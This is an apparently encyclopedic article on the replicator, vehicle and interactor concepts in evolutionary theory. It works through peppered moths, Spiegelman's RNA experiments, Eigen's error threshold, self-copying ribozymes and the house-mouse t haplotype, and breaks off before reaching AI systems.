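# Replicators and vehicles in evolutionary theory, from genes to AI systems

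## What replicators, vehicles and interactors are

A replicator is anything that persists through time as a series of copies. A vehicle, or interactor, is anything that meets an environment as a unit and whose success or failure there affects which copies multiply. In the standard case, the replicators are genes and the vehicles are organisms. The Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins introduced the words "replicator" and "vehicle" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and the American philosopher David Hull introduced "interactor" in 1980. Both wanted terms that could cover more than genes and organisms, and writers have since applied them to business routines, computer programs and AI models.

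Dawkins and Hull were trying to clear up a confusion about the phrase "unit of selection". Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, complained of a "systematic ambiguity" in the phrase. Some biologists applied it to genes, because genes pass on their structure largely intact from one generation to the next. Others applied it to organisms, because how organisms fare in their environment affects which genes leave more copies. Because the two groups meant different things by the phrase, each could think the other wrong even when both were right.

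### Moths on sooty trees

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970, in what Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* treats as the classic statement. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

The peppered moth is the textbook case of natural selection. It has a dark form and a pale form. Where factory soot has blackened the trees, birds find the pale moths more easily. Suppose 100 dark moths and 900 pale ones settle in a sooty wood, and birds eat a fifth of the dark ones and half of the pale ones. That leaves 80 dark moths and 450 pale ones, so the dark share has risen from 10 percent to about 15 percent before any of the moths have reproduced.

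This affects the next generation's colour only if the difference in colour is inherited. A gene, roughly, is a length of DNA that affects how a body develops or works. An allele is an alternative version of a gene that can occupy the same place, or locus, on a chromosome. The phenotype is the observable result, in this case wing colour. If the dark moths carry a different allele from the pale ones, the survivors pass on a larger proportion of dark alleles than their own parents did. If the dark moths had only rubbed against the soot, the birds would have eaten the same moths, but the next generation would be as pale as the last. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) makes this point with prey animals that differ in running speed for non-genetic reasons. The fast ones survive, but the population does not evolve.

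A gene is "for" dark wings only in the sense that, in a normal environment, moths with this allele come out darker than moths with the alternative. It does not make the wing dark on its own, since a great many genes help build a wing, and most of them also do other things. Dawkins compares genes to the words of a recipe. No crumb of a cake corresponds to the third word, but if a baker changes that word, every cake from the new version may differ from every cake from the old. If all moths were dark and always had been, there would be no gene for dark wings in this sense, because there would be no difference to explain.

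Alleles at the same locus also compete with each other in a way that genes at different loci do not. Each moth has two places for the colour gene, one on each of a pair of chromosomes, so the 530 survivors have 1,060 places. The dark allele's share of these can grow only if the pale allele's share shrinks. From this point of view, genes at other loci are part of the environment, like the weather or the birds.

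### Williams's gene and the dispute over groups

The question of what selection works on became pressing in the 1960s because of altruism. Biologists use the word for behaviour that lowers an animal's chances of survival and raises another's, regardless of what, if anything, the animal feels. On the face of it, selection should get rid of such behaviour. One explanation was group selection, in which groups of altruists outlast groups of selfish animals, so altruism spreads for the good of the group or even the species.

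A selfish member of a group benefits from the others' help without helping in return, so it leaves more offspring than they do, and altruism tends to decline even while the group as a whole prospers. Group selection can overcome this only if the genetic differences between groups are large compared with those within a group. Dawkins wrote in 1981 that biologists agreed this could not happen in nature except under very special conditions, but that agreement did not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) reports that laboratory, field and breeding experiments found selection among groups to be very effective at producing evolutionary change, although Dawkins did not accept such experiments as genuine group selection.

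The American biologist George C. Williams gave the dispute its most useful definition in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as any hereditary information under a favourable or unfavourable selection bias "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change". Endogenous change is change that occurs without selection, chiefly through mutation. Suppose the dark allele gains 5 percent on the pale one in each generation and mutates once in every 100,000 copies. The selection bias is then 5,000 times the rate of change, so the allele easily counts as an evolutionary gene. Sexual reproduction, however, breaks up the complete set of genes in a particular dark moth every time. If this break-up counts as change, the rate is close to 100 percent per generation, far higher than any realistic selection bias, and the complete set does not count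 as an evolutionary gene.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) remarks that this is a definition rather than a discovery. The definition doesn't mention DNA, so hereditary information in any material would qualify, provided selection acted on it faster than it decayed.

It also suggests another way to explain altruism. In Dawkins's example of maternal care, genes that make mothers look after their young tend to become common because the young often carry copies of those genes and are more likely to survive than neglected infants. This explanation doesn't require mothers to act for the good of the species. "Selfish", in *The Selfish Gene*, refers only to this sort of effect on survival.

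### Dawkins's replicator and vehicle

In 1976 Dawkins defined the gene more narrowly than Williams did, as a portion of chromosome that could last for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection. He accepted that its boundaries could be fuzzy. If neighbouring genes are inherited together so reliably that selection would eliminate the cluster long before reproduction split it, one may as well treat the cluster as a single gene.

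The reference to chromosomes had made the definition less general, and the word "replicator" made it general again. In a 1978 paper, "Replicator Selection and the Extended Phenotype", Dawkins proposed using it in place of "gene", which he thought caused too much confusion. By *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he had shortened the definition of a replicator to "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He had also by then coined the word "meme" for the unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation.

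The 1982 definition is broad. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, observes that if copying only requires that one thing help to cause another that resembles it, then human thumbs are replicators. The definition also does not require a thing to copy itself, so a page copied by a photocopier is a replicator. Lewontin objected to the common description of genes as self-replicating, since proteins in the cell do the copying and use the gene as a model. He seems right about the chemistry, but his point does not count against the definition.

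Dawkins named three properties that make a replicator successful. Longevity is how long a replicator lasts, fecundity is how quickly copies of it appear, and copying fidelity is how closely the copies match the original.

Longevity is the property that people misread. It belongs to the line of copies, whose sequence can last for thousands of years, rather than to any physical molecule. When a cell copies its DNA, each of the two new molecules keeps one old strand and gains one new one, so each contains only half of the original. The moth that carried the original will be dead within the year. Dawkins was less clear about this at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1976 account included the stability of individual molecules, while his 1982 account emphasized the line of descent. Longevity in this later sense depends heavily on the other two properties, because a line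 that multiplies slowly can easily die out by accident, and one that copies badly soon turns into something else.

Dawkins also sorted replicators in two independent ways. An active replicator has some influence on its own chances of being copied, and a passive one has none. The dark allele is active because it darkens the wing and so keeps birds away. The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives as its passive example a section of DNA that the cell never transcribes, so nothing is made from it. Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which could have an indefinitely long line of descendants, from dead-end replicators, which could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* give the example of a chicken, in which the DNA in the egg is germ-line and the DNA in the wing is dead-end.

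The moth shows why both distinctions are useful. Copies of the dark allele in the wing cells help produce the colour, and all die with the moth. But the colour keeps the moth alive, and the moth's eggs or sperm contain copies of the same allele. Dawkins expected adaptations to build up around replicators that are both active and germ-line, since only these can affect their own chances of being copied and last long enough, as a line of copies, for the effects to accumulate.

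Selection can still happen among dead-end replicators. During an infection, the genes in certain white blood cells mutate very fast, and the cells that bind best to the invader multiply. This process has variation, copying and differential success, but its results die with the body and its mutation rate would be ruinous in the germ line. Low mutation and an endless line of descendants therefore seem to be features of ordinary genetic evolution rather than of selection in general.

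Dawkins defined a vehicle in 1982 as "any relatively discrete entity" that houses replicators and can be regarded as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride ...". A moth, for example, is a vehicle for its alleles. In Lewontin's recipe, as Prieto lays it out, the vehicle accounts for the first two ingredients, variation and differences in success, and the replicator accounts for the third, inheritance.

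### Why a moth is not a replicator

Dawkins had two reasons for denying that moths make copies of themselves. The first is that sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes. A moth puts only half of its genes into each egg or sperm, and in the cell division that produces these (meiosis), paired chromosomes line up and swap segments. Because of this swapping, called crossing-over, a moth rarely passes on even a single chromosome intact. The shorter a stretch of DNA, the less likely a swap is to cut through it. So the dark allele can come down through many generations unchanged, while a moth's full combination of genes occurs only once.

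If meiosis were the only reason organisms don't count as replicators, asexual organisms would be replicators. A female stick insect that reproduces without mating has daughters with the same genes as herself. Dawkins admitted in a later endnote to *The Selfish Gene*, reproduced in Quotables' *selfish gene genes eye view* (2018), that the argument from meiosis was "only half the story". The other half is that a true copy should reproduce whatever is in the original, including accidental changes. If a stick insect loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with six. If a mutation alters the DNA in her egg, the daughter from that egg has the altered DNA and can pass it on. The stick insect's genome is therefore a replicator, but the stick insect is not.

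This second argument is weaker than the first, because some changes outside the DNA sequence do pass from parent to offspring, for example through chemical marks on the DNA. Hull's example is the paramecium, a single-celled creature with a structured outer coat, which passes changes in the coat directly to its daughter cells when it divides. Hull accepted that asexual organisms could be replicators, and even sexual ones in species with very little genetic variation. Both men agree that most moths, beetles and people are not replicators.

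### Hull's replicator, interactor and lineage

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in 1977 that selection "cannot see genes" and has to use bodies as an intermediary. Dawkins replied that of course it uses bodies, and that he could not imagine what direct visibility would mean. Birds catch moths rather than alleles, but the moths die whether or not they are caught, and only the alleles persist, as copies. Godfrey-Smith reads the two sides as stressing different parts of a recipe that both accepted, with Dawkins strict about what it takes to pass on structure and Gould strict about what it takes to be the thing that succeeds or fails.

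Hull's solution was to define the two roles separately and treat them as equally important. In his 1980 wording, a replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". An interactor is an entity that interacts directly with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. In the moth example, the alleles are the replicators and whole moths are the interactors. Dawkins's competing term, "vehicle", applies equally well to the moths.

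The 1988 wording drops "directly" from both definitions. A replicator now "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". "Largely" allows for copying errors. "Successive" matters more, because it means the copies must themselves be copied. Hull says that a gene that served as a template for copy after copy would not be a replicator if none of those copies ever produced another. Dawkins's 1982 definition would count it as a replicator, though only a dead-end one. The new definition of the interactor explicitly requires that the interaction *causes* replication to be differential.

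That causal requirement distinguishes selection from chance. Suppose a falling branch happens to crush mostly pale moths. The dark allele becomes more common, just as it did when birds were hunting the moths, but wing colour had nothing to do with it. Biologists call this drift, which Hull describes as differential replication without interaction. In selection, on his account, differences in how well interactors survive and reproduce cause differences in how widely the replicators that produced them are copied.

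A third term, "lineage", refers to the thing that evolves. A single allele does not evolve, since a changed allele is a different allele, and neither does a single moth. In 1980 Hull used the term for entities that evolve as a result of selection on interactors. His 1988 definition drops the requirement of selection and covers anything that persists indefinitely through replication, "either in the same or an altered state". The moth population of the wood, which darkens over the generations, is a lineage. The solar system has also changed over time, but not through copying, so it is not a lineage.

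The same entity can fill both of Hull's roles. DNA is a replicator, but it also unwinds and reacts with its surroundings in the cell, so it can be an interactor too. Hull thought that at the origin of life the same entities must have filled both roles, and that the roles later separated because a structure with two jobs usually does neither very well. What fills a role can even change within one season. In some colonial wasps, a nest starts with several queens, and all but one are eventually killed. As that happens, according to Hull, selection shifts from the individual wasp to the whole nest.

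Two roles may not be enough to settle every argument about units of selection. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd found two more questions mixed up in that phrase: what ultimately benefits from selection, and what has the adaptations that selection builds? Godfrey-Smith suspects that talk of an "ultimate" beneficiary is only metaphor, and that once we know which things survived and spread, there is no further fact to find. Lloyd's second question has more substance. Selection made dark moths common, but dark moths had been there from the start, and no new structure appeared. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, selection accumulated changes over many generations until it produced beak shapes outside the original range. So a moth can be an interactor, and selection can act on its colour, without producing a new structure. Other critics go further and deny that selection needs replicators at all.

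Anyone who wants to apply these terms to something other than the moths has to answer four questions. The first is what is being copied, which in the moths is the alleles for wing colour. The second is how closely the copies match. The moths' alleles match very closely, with a rare mutation. The third is what interacts as a whole with its environment, so that some copies spread and others disappear. Here it is the moth. The fourth is who controls the copying. In the wood nobody does, since the machinery of the cell copies the DNA and the birds have no plan for the moths. If a breeder let only the dark moths mate, only the fourth answer would change.

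## RNA copied in a test tube: measuring longevity, fecundity and fidelity

Dawkins's longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity are hard to measure together in wild moths, but much easier to measure in a test tube of RNA. RNA is a chain molecule closely related to DNA, and some viruses use it as their genetic material. It has four kinds of chemical letter (A, C, G and U). A generation takes minutes, and experimenters can freeze samples along the way and compare them later.

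### Spiegelman's serial transfers

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, 4,217 letters long according to the review *Viruses and Evolution*. An enzyme called Qβ replicase copies this strand. By 1965 the American molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his group had shown that RNA made by the replicase in a test tube could still direct the production of complete viruses. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman then asked what would happen to the RNA if all it had to do was multiply as fast as possible.

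They put a little viral RNA into 0.25 millilitres of liquid containing the replicase and the four RNA nucleotides, and kept it at 35°C for 20 minutes. Then they moved 0.02 millilitres into a tube of fresh replicase and nucleotides, and repeated the process for 74 transfers. After the first 13 reactions they cut the wait to 15 minutes, and then in stages to 5, so that molecules that were slow to copy had less and less time to finish.

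After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, full-length viral RNA had disappeared. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its original length.

Shorter molecules outcompeted longer ones because the replicase adds letters one at a time and so finishes a short chain sooner. In bacteria, a strand that lost the genes for the virus's coat or for its part of the replicase could not keep spreading from cell to cell. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the replicase and no coat was needed, so those genes only slowed copying.

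Shortening alone would have made new molecules appear about six times as fast, because each needed only 17 percent as many letters as the original RNA. The final variant also took up letters 2.6 times as fast, so new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast. Mills and colleagues inferred that the variant had also become better at interacting with the replicase. Random fragments of the viral RNA could not complete the copying. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

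Selection in the tube can also favour traits other than shortness. The same review describes a repeat of the experiment with a small amount of ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks RNA copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three single-letter mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original RNA.

The transfers also tested the longevity of each line of copies, which depended on whether its fecundity kept up with the dilution. Each transfer carried over only about 8 percent of the liquid, so a line of RNA had to multiply about twelvefold between transfers to maintain its numbers. Over 74 transfers the total dilution exceeded 10^75, so no molecule from the first tube could have reached the last one.

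### One molecule in both roles

When Qβ infects a bacterium, its RNA is the replicator, and the virus particle that carries the RNA is an interactor in Hull's sense. In the test tube there is no particle, and the RNA's own length, shape and ability to bind the replicase determine how fast the enzyme copies it, so the RNA is both replicator and interactor. Mills and colleagues compared this to the time before cells, when selection presumably acted "directly on the genetic material".

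Hull's distinction still applies, because two strands with different sequences could be equally fast to copy, and then selection would not favour either.

The review *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the replicase, not the RNA, did the copying. The replicase could not evolve because the experimenters used the same preparation of it throughout. They also chose the temperature and the timing. They transferred a sample of whatever molecules were present, rather than picking out the short ones as a breeder would, and molecules that were copied faster made up more of the sample.

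Copying an RNA sequence takes two steps. The enzyme pairs A with U and G with C, so it first makes a complementary strand. Copying that strand gives back the original sequence. An error in either step can change the final sequence, so both steps matter when measuring fidelity.

### How long a sequence can survive

If the copying machinery inserts the right letter with probability q, and errors at different positions are independent, it copies a sequence of L letters perfectly with probability q^L. At 99 percent accuracy per letter, that probability is 37 percent for a sequence of 100 letters and about 4 × 10^-19 for the full Qβ genome.

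The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how long a sequence can be before errors overwhelm selection. Suppose the best sequence produces s copies in the time a mutant produces one. On average, s × q^L of those copies are perfect. If we ignore the rare mutants that mutate back, each round multiplies the best sequence's share of the population by about s × q^L when it is scarce. The sequence recovers if this number is above 1, but dwindles if it is below 1, even though the machinery still copies it faster than anything else in the tube.

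The condition for survival is therefore s × q^L > 1. Taking logarithms gives L < ln(s) / (−ln q), and when q is close to 1 this is very nearly

L < ln(s) / (1 − q).

For q = 0.99 and s = 10, the limit, called the error threshold, is 2.303 / 0.01, or about 230 letters. Below this length, the best sequence settles at a share of (s × q^L − 1) / (s − 1) of the population, and its mutants make up the rest.

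| Length in letters | Chance of a perfect copy | Final share of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 4% |
| 250 | 8% | 0% |

*Values for q = 0.99 and s = 10.*

The length limit is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage s, so raising s from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to 460 letters. Cutting the error rate to a tenth instead raises it to 2,300. The formula also makes Williams's definition of the gene more exact, since L × (1 − q) is the average number of errors per copy, which must stay below ln(s) to meet the threshold.

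Eigen's paradox follows from this limit. Accurate copying needs elaborate machinery, which in modern cells includes large protein enzymes that check and repair the copies. The instructions for such machinery are far longer than 230 letters. But a genome that long cannot survive without accurate copying, so it is hard to see how either could have come first.

Many researchers think that early life used RNA for both its genetic material and its enzymes (the "RNA world" hypothesis). In that case, a single RNA enzyme would have to be long enough to copy RNA accurately, but short enough that copying at that accuracy would preserve its own sequence. *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex* (2026) shows why accurate copiers tend to be long. In the enzyme studied, laboratory evolution had added sections around an older core, and these sections hold the strand and the incoming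 letter in position.

### Testing the threshold

*RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA* (Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce, 2024) compared two RNA enzymes on either side of the error threshold. Both enzymes copied the hammerhead, a small RNA that cuts other RNA. Over the full cycle from strand to complement and back, the older enzyme was 81.4 percent accurate per letter and the newer one 89.1 percent. In each of eight rounds, the team selected the hammerheads that could still cut.

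With the older enzyme, more than half of the hammerheads had at least five mutations by the third round, and by the eighth the population had almost lost the ability to cut. With the newer enzyme, the population could still cut after eight rounds and had produced new variants whose overall fitness was three to eight times that of the original.

Whether the newer enzyme is accurate enough depends on how many of the 27 copied letters matter. At 89.1 percent accuracy per letter, only about 4 percent of copies would be perfect. In Eigen's simple model, which treats every mutation as equally harmful, the original would then need a more than twentyfold advantage over its mutants to survive. But only 10 of the letters are completely intolerant of change. If the other 17 did not matter at all, about 31 percent of copies would be good enough, and a little over a threefold advantage would do. On the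 same assumption, the older enzyme would require a nearly eightfold advantage.

A typical copy in this experiment had a couple of errors. Papastavrou and colleagues describe the object of selection as a "quasispecies", a cloud of closely related sequences around a common one. This fits awkwardly with Hull's requirement that a replicator pass on its structure "largely intact", because much of the sequence could change, although the parts needed for cutting persisted.

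The new variants also show a trade-off between Hull's two roles. All five that the team tested were easier to copy than the original but 1.5 to 3 times worse at cutting. Most of their mutations loosened a folded section that the hammerhead needs for cutting but that the copying enzyme has trouble getting through. Hull's suspicion that a structure with two jobs usually does neither very well seems right in this case.

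The newer copying enzyme is 182 letters long. Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that it would need to copy with 97 to 98 percent accuracy to sustain its own evolution, if selection were strong and many of its letters could change harmlessly.

### RNA enzymes that copy themselves

Lincoln and Joyce (2009), in *Self-Sustained Replication of an RNA Enzyme*, avoided much of the difficulty by copying RNA in large pieces. They made two RNA enzymes, each about 70 letters long. Each enzyme joins two ready-made pieces to form the other, so the pair needs four kinds of piece and no proteins. The population doubled in about an hour and could keep growing as long as the experimenters supplied more pieces. Joyce told Chemistry World, in *An evolving, self-replicating RNA system adds weight to 'RNA World' theory*, that this was the first case outside biology of "molecular information having been immortalised".

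The enzymes could also evolve, within limits. Joyce's *Self-sustained Evolution of RNA* describes a contest among 12 such pairs that differed in both component pieces. Occasionally an enzyme joined mismatched pieces into a new combination. Over 100 hours, the population went through 20 rounds of twentyfold growth and twentyfold dilution. By the end, three new combinations made up a third of the population. They grew faster than the others in the mixture and tended to help produce one another.

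The copying worked well partly because there was so little to copy. Most of each enzyme came ready-made, and the only heritable information was which of 12 versions it had at each of two places, which allows 144 combinations. With an effective genome length (L) of 2, the enzymes easily satisfied Eigen's limit. Joyce accepted that they did not have enough genetic complexity for a new function to evolve. The Salk Institute (2024) reported that his group has since made left-handed and right-handed versions of an RNA enzyme that copy each other exponentially.

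An enzyme that copied itself from small, general-purpose parts would have far more room to evolve. Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge has come closest to making one. In 2025 the group reported that an RNA enzyme could copy other RNA exponentially under cycles of freezing, thawing and changing acidity. But the older RNA-copying enzymes were about 150 to 300 letters long, and none had produced itself or its complement.

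In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for a much shorter enzyme. They started with about 12 trillion random sequences and, after 18 rounds of selection, trimmed the winner to 45 letters. The result, QT45, builds RNA from three-letter blocks in ice at −7°C, where freezing concentrates the ingredients.

QT45 can perform both halves of the copying cycle, but so far only in separate reactions. For QT45 to make its complement, some strands have to unfold and serve as templates while others stay folded and copy them. Making QT45 from the complement is difficult because the two strands pair perfectly and form an inactive double strand. The team reduced this problem by adding a six-letter piece that competes with QT45 for the same place on the template.

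The three criteria show how far QT45 is from sustaining itself:

- **Fecundity.** The yield was 0.24 percent for the complement and 0.17 percent for QT45 itself, after 72 days in each case.
- **Longevity.** Individual molecules have a half-life of about 117 days under the team's standard conditions. At that rate about a third would decay in 72 days, far more than the copying replaces.
- **Fidelity.** When QT45 made its complement from a mixture of all 64 possible blocks, it was 94.1 percent accurate per letter. With a tenfold advantage over mutants, Eigen's formula gives a limit of 39 letters, slightly less than the 45 that QT45 needs.

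Gianni and colleagues also ran a more realistic model, using the effects of mutations they had measured in QT45. At QT45's present accuracy, working versions would make up less than 0.5 percent of the population. At 97.4 percent accuracy, which a larger RNA enzyme has reached, they would make up about 12 percent. QT45's small size lowers the accuracy threshold, but most mutations damage it, so it tolerates copying errors less well than the hammerhead did.

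This is progress on Eigen's paradox. With a tenfold advantage over its mutants, a 182-letter enzyme needs an accuracy of nearly 99 percent per letter, while a 45-letter enzyme needs about 95 percent. But the paradox will remain until an enzyme this short can copy itself accurately and quickly enough to persist.

### Antibodies and the need for fidelity

B cells are white blood cells that make antibodies, proteins that stick to invaders such as viruses. During an infection, an enzyme mutates their antibody genes at roughly one letter in a thousand per cell division, about a million times the ordinary rate. Cells whose antibodies bind more tightly are more likely to get the signals they need to survive and divide again, so the antibodies improve over a few weeks.

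Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, treat the immune system's antibody response, evolution by genes, and learning from the consequences of behaviour as three cases of selection. They argue that selection requires copying to alternate with interaction, so that the interaction affects which changes get passed on. In the immune system, the antibody genes are the replicators, and the B cells that carry the antibodies are reasonable candidates for the interactors.

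Selection still appears to need high fidelity here. The mutations fall mainly in two stretches of DNA totalling about 700 letters. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about half of the copies of these stretches have no mutation at all, and by Eigen's formula a twofold advantage is enough for selection to maintain a sequence of nearly 700 letters. The mutation rate is very high for a human cell, but low enough for selection to preserve most of the advantageous sequences.

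Across the roughly six billion letters of a human cell's genome, the same rate would introduce about six million errors at each division. B cells avoid this because the mutations are concentrated in the antibody genes and largely stop once a cell matures into a long-lived memory cell. The rest of the genome, including the genes for the copying machinery, must still be copied accurately.

How accurately a replicator must be copied depends on its length and on the strength of selection. An accuracy of 89 percent per letter was enough for the hammerhead but would quickly ruin a longer sequence such as an antibody gene. Fidelity also matters more for keeping improvements than for selection itself. When Papastavrou's team used the older enzyme, they still selected for cutting in every round, but errors destroyed the gains faster than selection could build them up. Exact copying, as with a computer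 file, removes Eigen's limit on length, but new variants must then come from something other than copying errors.

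## A mouse gene passed to most offspring: Dawkins's vehicle against Hull's interactor

In a sexual animal, an allele usually has an even chance of entering each egg or sperm. It can't gain on the alternative version inside the same body, so it spreads only if the animals that carry it leave more offspring. The t haplotype of house mice, a set of neighbouring genetic variants that are inherited together, is an exception. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary one, written +/t, passes t to about 90 percent of his offspring or more. But mice with two copies of t die before birth or, if they are males that survive, are sterile. Dawkins's and Hull's terms describe a dark moth equally well, but they differ over this mouse because t has an advantage among sperm even though it harms mice that inherit two copies.

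### How t gets into most of the offspring

Researchers first noticed the t haplotype because some mice were born without tails. In 1927 the geneticist Dobrovolskaia-Zavadskaia described a mutation that shortened the tails of mice. When the short-tailed mice bred with normal-looking mice, at least some of which descended from wild stock, some of the young had no tails. Bennett, in *Population Genetics of T/t Complex Mutations*, traces this to t, which the normal-looking mice had carried without visible signs.

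The t haplotype takes up about a third of chromosome 17 and contains 30 to 40 million letters of DNA, with hundreds of genes. A stretch this long would normally fit Williams's definition of a gene poorly, because crossing-over would cut through it in roughly one egg or sperm in five. But t contains four inversions, sections that run in the opposite direction from those on the ordinary chromosome, which prevent the two versions from swapping segments. The whole region is therefore inherited as one piece and counts as a single replicator. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues put the haplotype's age at 1.5 to 2 million years in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* (2011).

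A +/t male makes equal numbers of + and t sperm. The t haplotype produces a poison that damages the tails of the + sperm, and an antidote protects the t sperm. This does not happen in eggs, so females pass on t at the ordinary rate. In laboratory crosses, *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found t in 89.7 percent of 175 pups whose father was the carrier, but in 51.8 percent of 203 pups whose mother was.

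Most variants carry a mutation that kills an embryo in the womb if it inherits two copies of the same variant. An embryo with two different variants can survive because they can make up for each other's defects, but males with such a pair are sterile.

### Bruck's equilibrium

In 1957 D. Bruck calculated how common a lethal t should become. He assumed a very large population in which mice mate at random, +/t mice are as healthy as +/+ mice, and all t/t embryos die.

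Let q be the share of t among all copies of this chromosome region in adults. No adult has two copies of t, so a fraction 2q of adults are carriers. Half of a carrier female's eggs contain t, so its share among all eggs is q. A carrier male passes on t with probability m, so its share among successful sperm is 2mq.

An embryo gets t from both parents, and dies, with probability q × 2mq, or 2mq². It gets t from exactly one parent with probability q(1 − 2mq) + 2mq(1 − q), which simplifies to q(1 + 2m − 4mq). Dividing by the fraction of embryos that survive gives the share of carriers in the next generation:

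2q′ = q(1 + 2m − 4mq) / (1 − 2mq²).

When t is very rare, its share grows by a factor of about (1 + 2m)/2 per generation, or 1.4 if m is 0.9. As it becomes commoner, more embryos get two copies, and growth slows. Setting q′ equal to q gives

4mq² − 4mq + 2m − 1 = 0,

and therefore

q = 1/2 − √(m(1 − m)) / (2m).

The equation has a second solution, with a plus sign, but it exceeds one half, which would require more than 100 percent of adults to be carriers. For m = 0.9, the square root is 0.3, so q = 1/2 − 0.3/1.8, or one third.

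| Transmission by males (m) | Share of t (q) | Adults that carry t | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 67% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 45% | 90% | 40% |

*Equilibrium values in Bruck's model.*

With ordinary inheritance (m = 0.5), the lethal allele disappears. At m = 0.9, it settles at a frequency where it kills a fifth of all embryos in every generation. Carriers in this model are no healthier than other mice, so no mouse gains anything in return.

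### Why t is rarer in the wild

The t gene is much rarer than this in wild mice. Manser and colleagues cite field studies in which its share ranged from 5 to 15 percent. Estimates of the proportion of mice that carry it have varied widely. Dunn (1957), in *Studies of the genetic variability in populations of wild house mice*, thought it might be as high as 50 percent, and Bennett's pooled samples gave 25 percent. The largest surveys give lower figures. Carroll, Meagher and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness Effects of a Selfish Gene*, cite one that found t in 6.2 percent of 3,263 mice from three continents and another that found it in 12 percent of 1,068 Danish mice. By Bruck's formula, a 10 percent share of t corresponds to a transmission rate of only 61 percent.

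Richard Lewontin and L. C. Dunn suggested in 1960 that the size of breeding groups was responsible. They simulated groups of mice on a computer, drawing each generation's eggs and sperm at random. Groups of 20 mice behaved almost as Bruck's infinite population did. In groups of about eight, however, t was virtually certain to disappear, because by chance some generation would eventually lack it. A single carrier male joining the group could then reintroduce it. Bennett reports that wild mice live in groups of about 8 to 12, usually under a dominant male who keeps strangers out.

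An experiment on Great Gull Island, off New York, is consistent with this account. The island's mice had no t, and in 1956 and 1957 researchers released males carrying t near the centre. Samples from the following years showed t spreading across nearly the whole island. By 1969 it had disappeared from the samples, and it was still absent in 1970 and 1972. The experiment ended in 1974, when somebody let pet-shop mice escape on the island.

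One island is weak evidence, though, and later work has cast more doubt on whether small groups are a sufficient explanation. Lanchier and Neuhauser (2009), in *Spatially explicit non-Mendelian diploid model*, review a 1997 simulation by Durand and colleagues that produced realistic frequencies only within a very narrow range of conditions, of which migration between groups mattered most. In Lanchier and Neuhauser's own model, mice compete only with near neighbours. They prove that in one dimension this local competition can eliminate one version of the chromosome where a well-mixed population would keep both, and they suggest that it might also explain why t is rare. But their model doesn't distinguish males from females, a serious omission because only males pass t to most of their offspring. Manser and colleagues also point to evidence that t is rarer in larger populations, the opposite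 of what we would expect if it were being lost by chance in small groups.

Carriers might be less fit than other mice. Carroll and colleagues put 234 wild-derived mice into ten large enclosures and examined nearly 2,000 of their offspring. After one generation, t was 48.5 percent rarer than expected from its 88 percent transmission rate, and 34.3 percent rarer than expected even with ordinary inheritance. Carrier males were less able to hold territories, and females mate mostly with males that hold them. This disadvantage would not show up in laboratory cages, where males don't have to defend territories.

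The harm doesn't seem to be universal. Manser and colleagues followed mice in a barn near Zurich and sampled 2,177 pups. The share of t fell over five and a half years, although carrier females lived longer than other females. The team also ruled out inbreeding and the division of the population into small groups as causes of the decline. They propose that carrier males are at a disadvantage when females mate with several males, because t disables many of a carrier's sperm. At a transmission rate of 90 percent, a carrier delivers only about 56 percent as many working sperm as a +/+ male.

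In their model, this shortage alone reduces the number of carriers by only about a fifth, even if every female mates twice. The effect becomes large if the carriers' remaining sperm are also poorer competitors. Two earlier studies suggest they are. When a carrier competed with a +/+ male, the carrier fathered 17 percent of the offspring in one study and 22 percent in the other, but those figures come from three and eight litters, respectively.

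The transmission rate may also be lower outside standard laboratory crosses. Lenington (1991) found it considerably lower in litters that females conceived just after giving birth, and Baker, in *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse Mus musculus domesticus field populations*, reports ordinary Mendelian inheritance in the field. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and their relative importance probably differs between populations.

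### Sperm, mice and groups as interactors

The replicator in this case is the t haplotype, which competes with the ordinary version of the same region. The interactor is harder to identify, because Hull's definition fits several things at different stages of the same life cycle.

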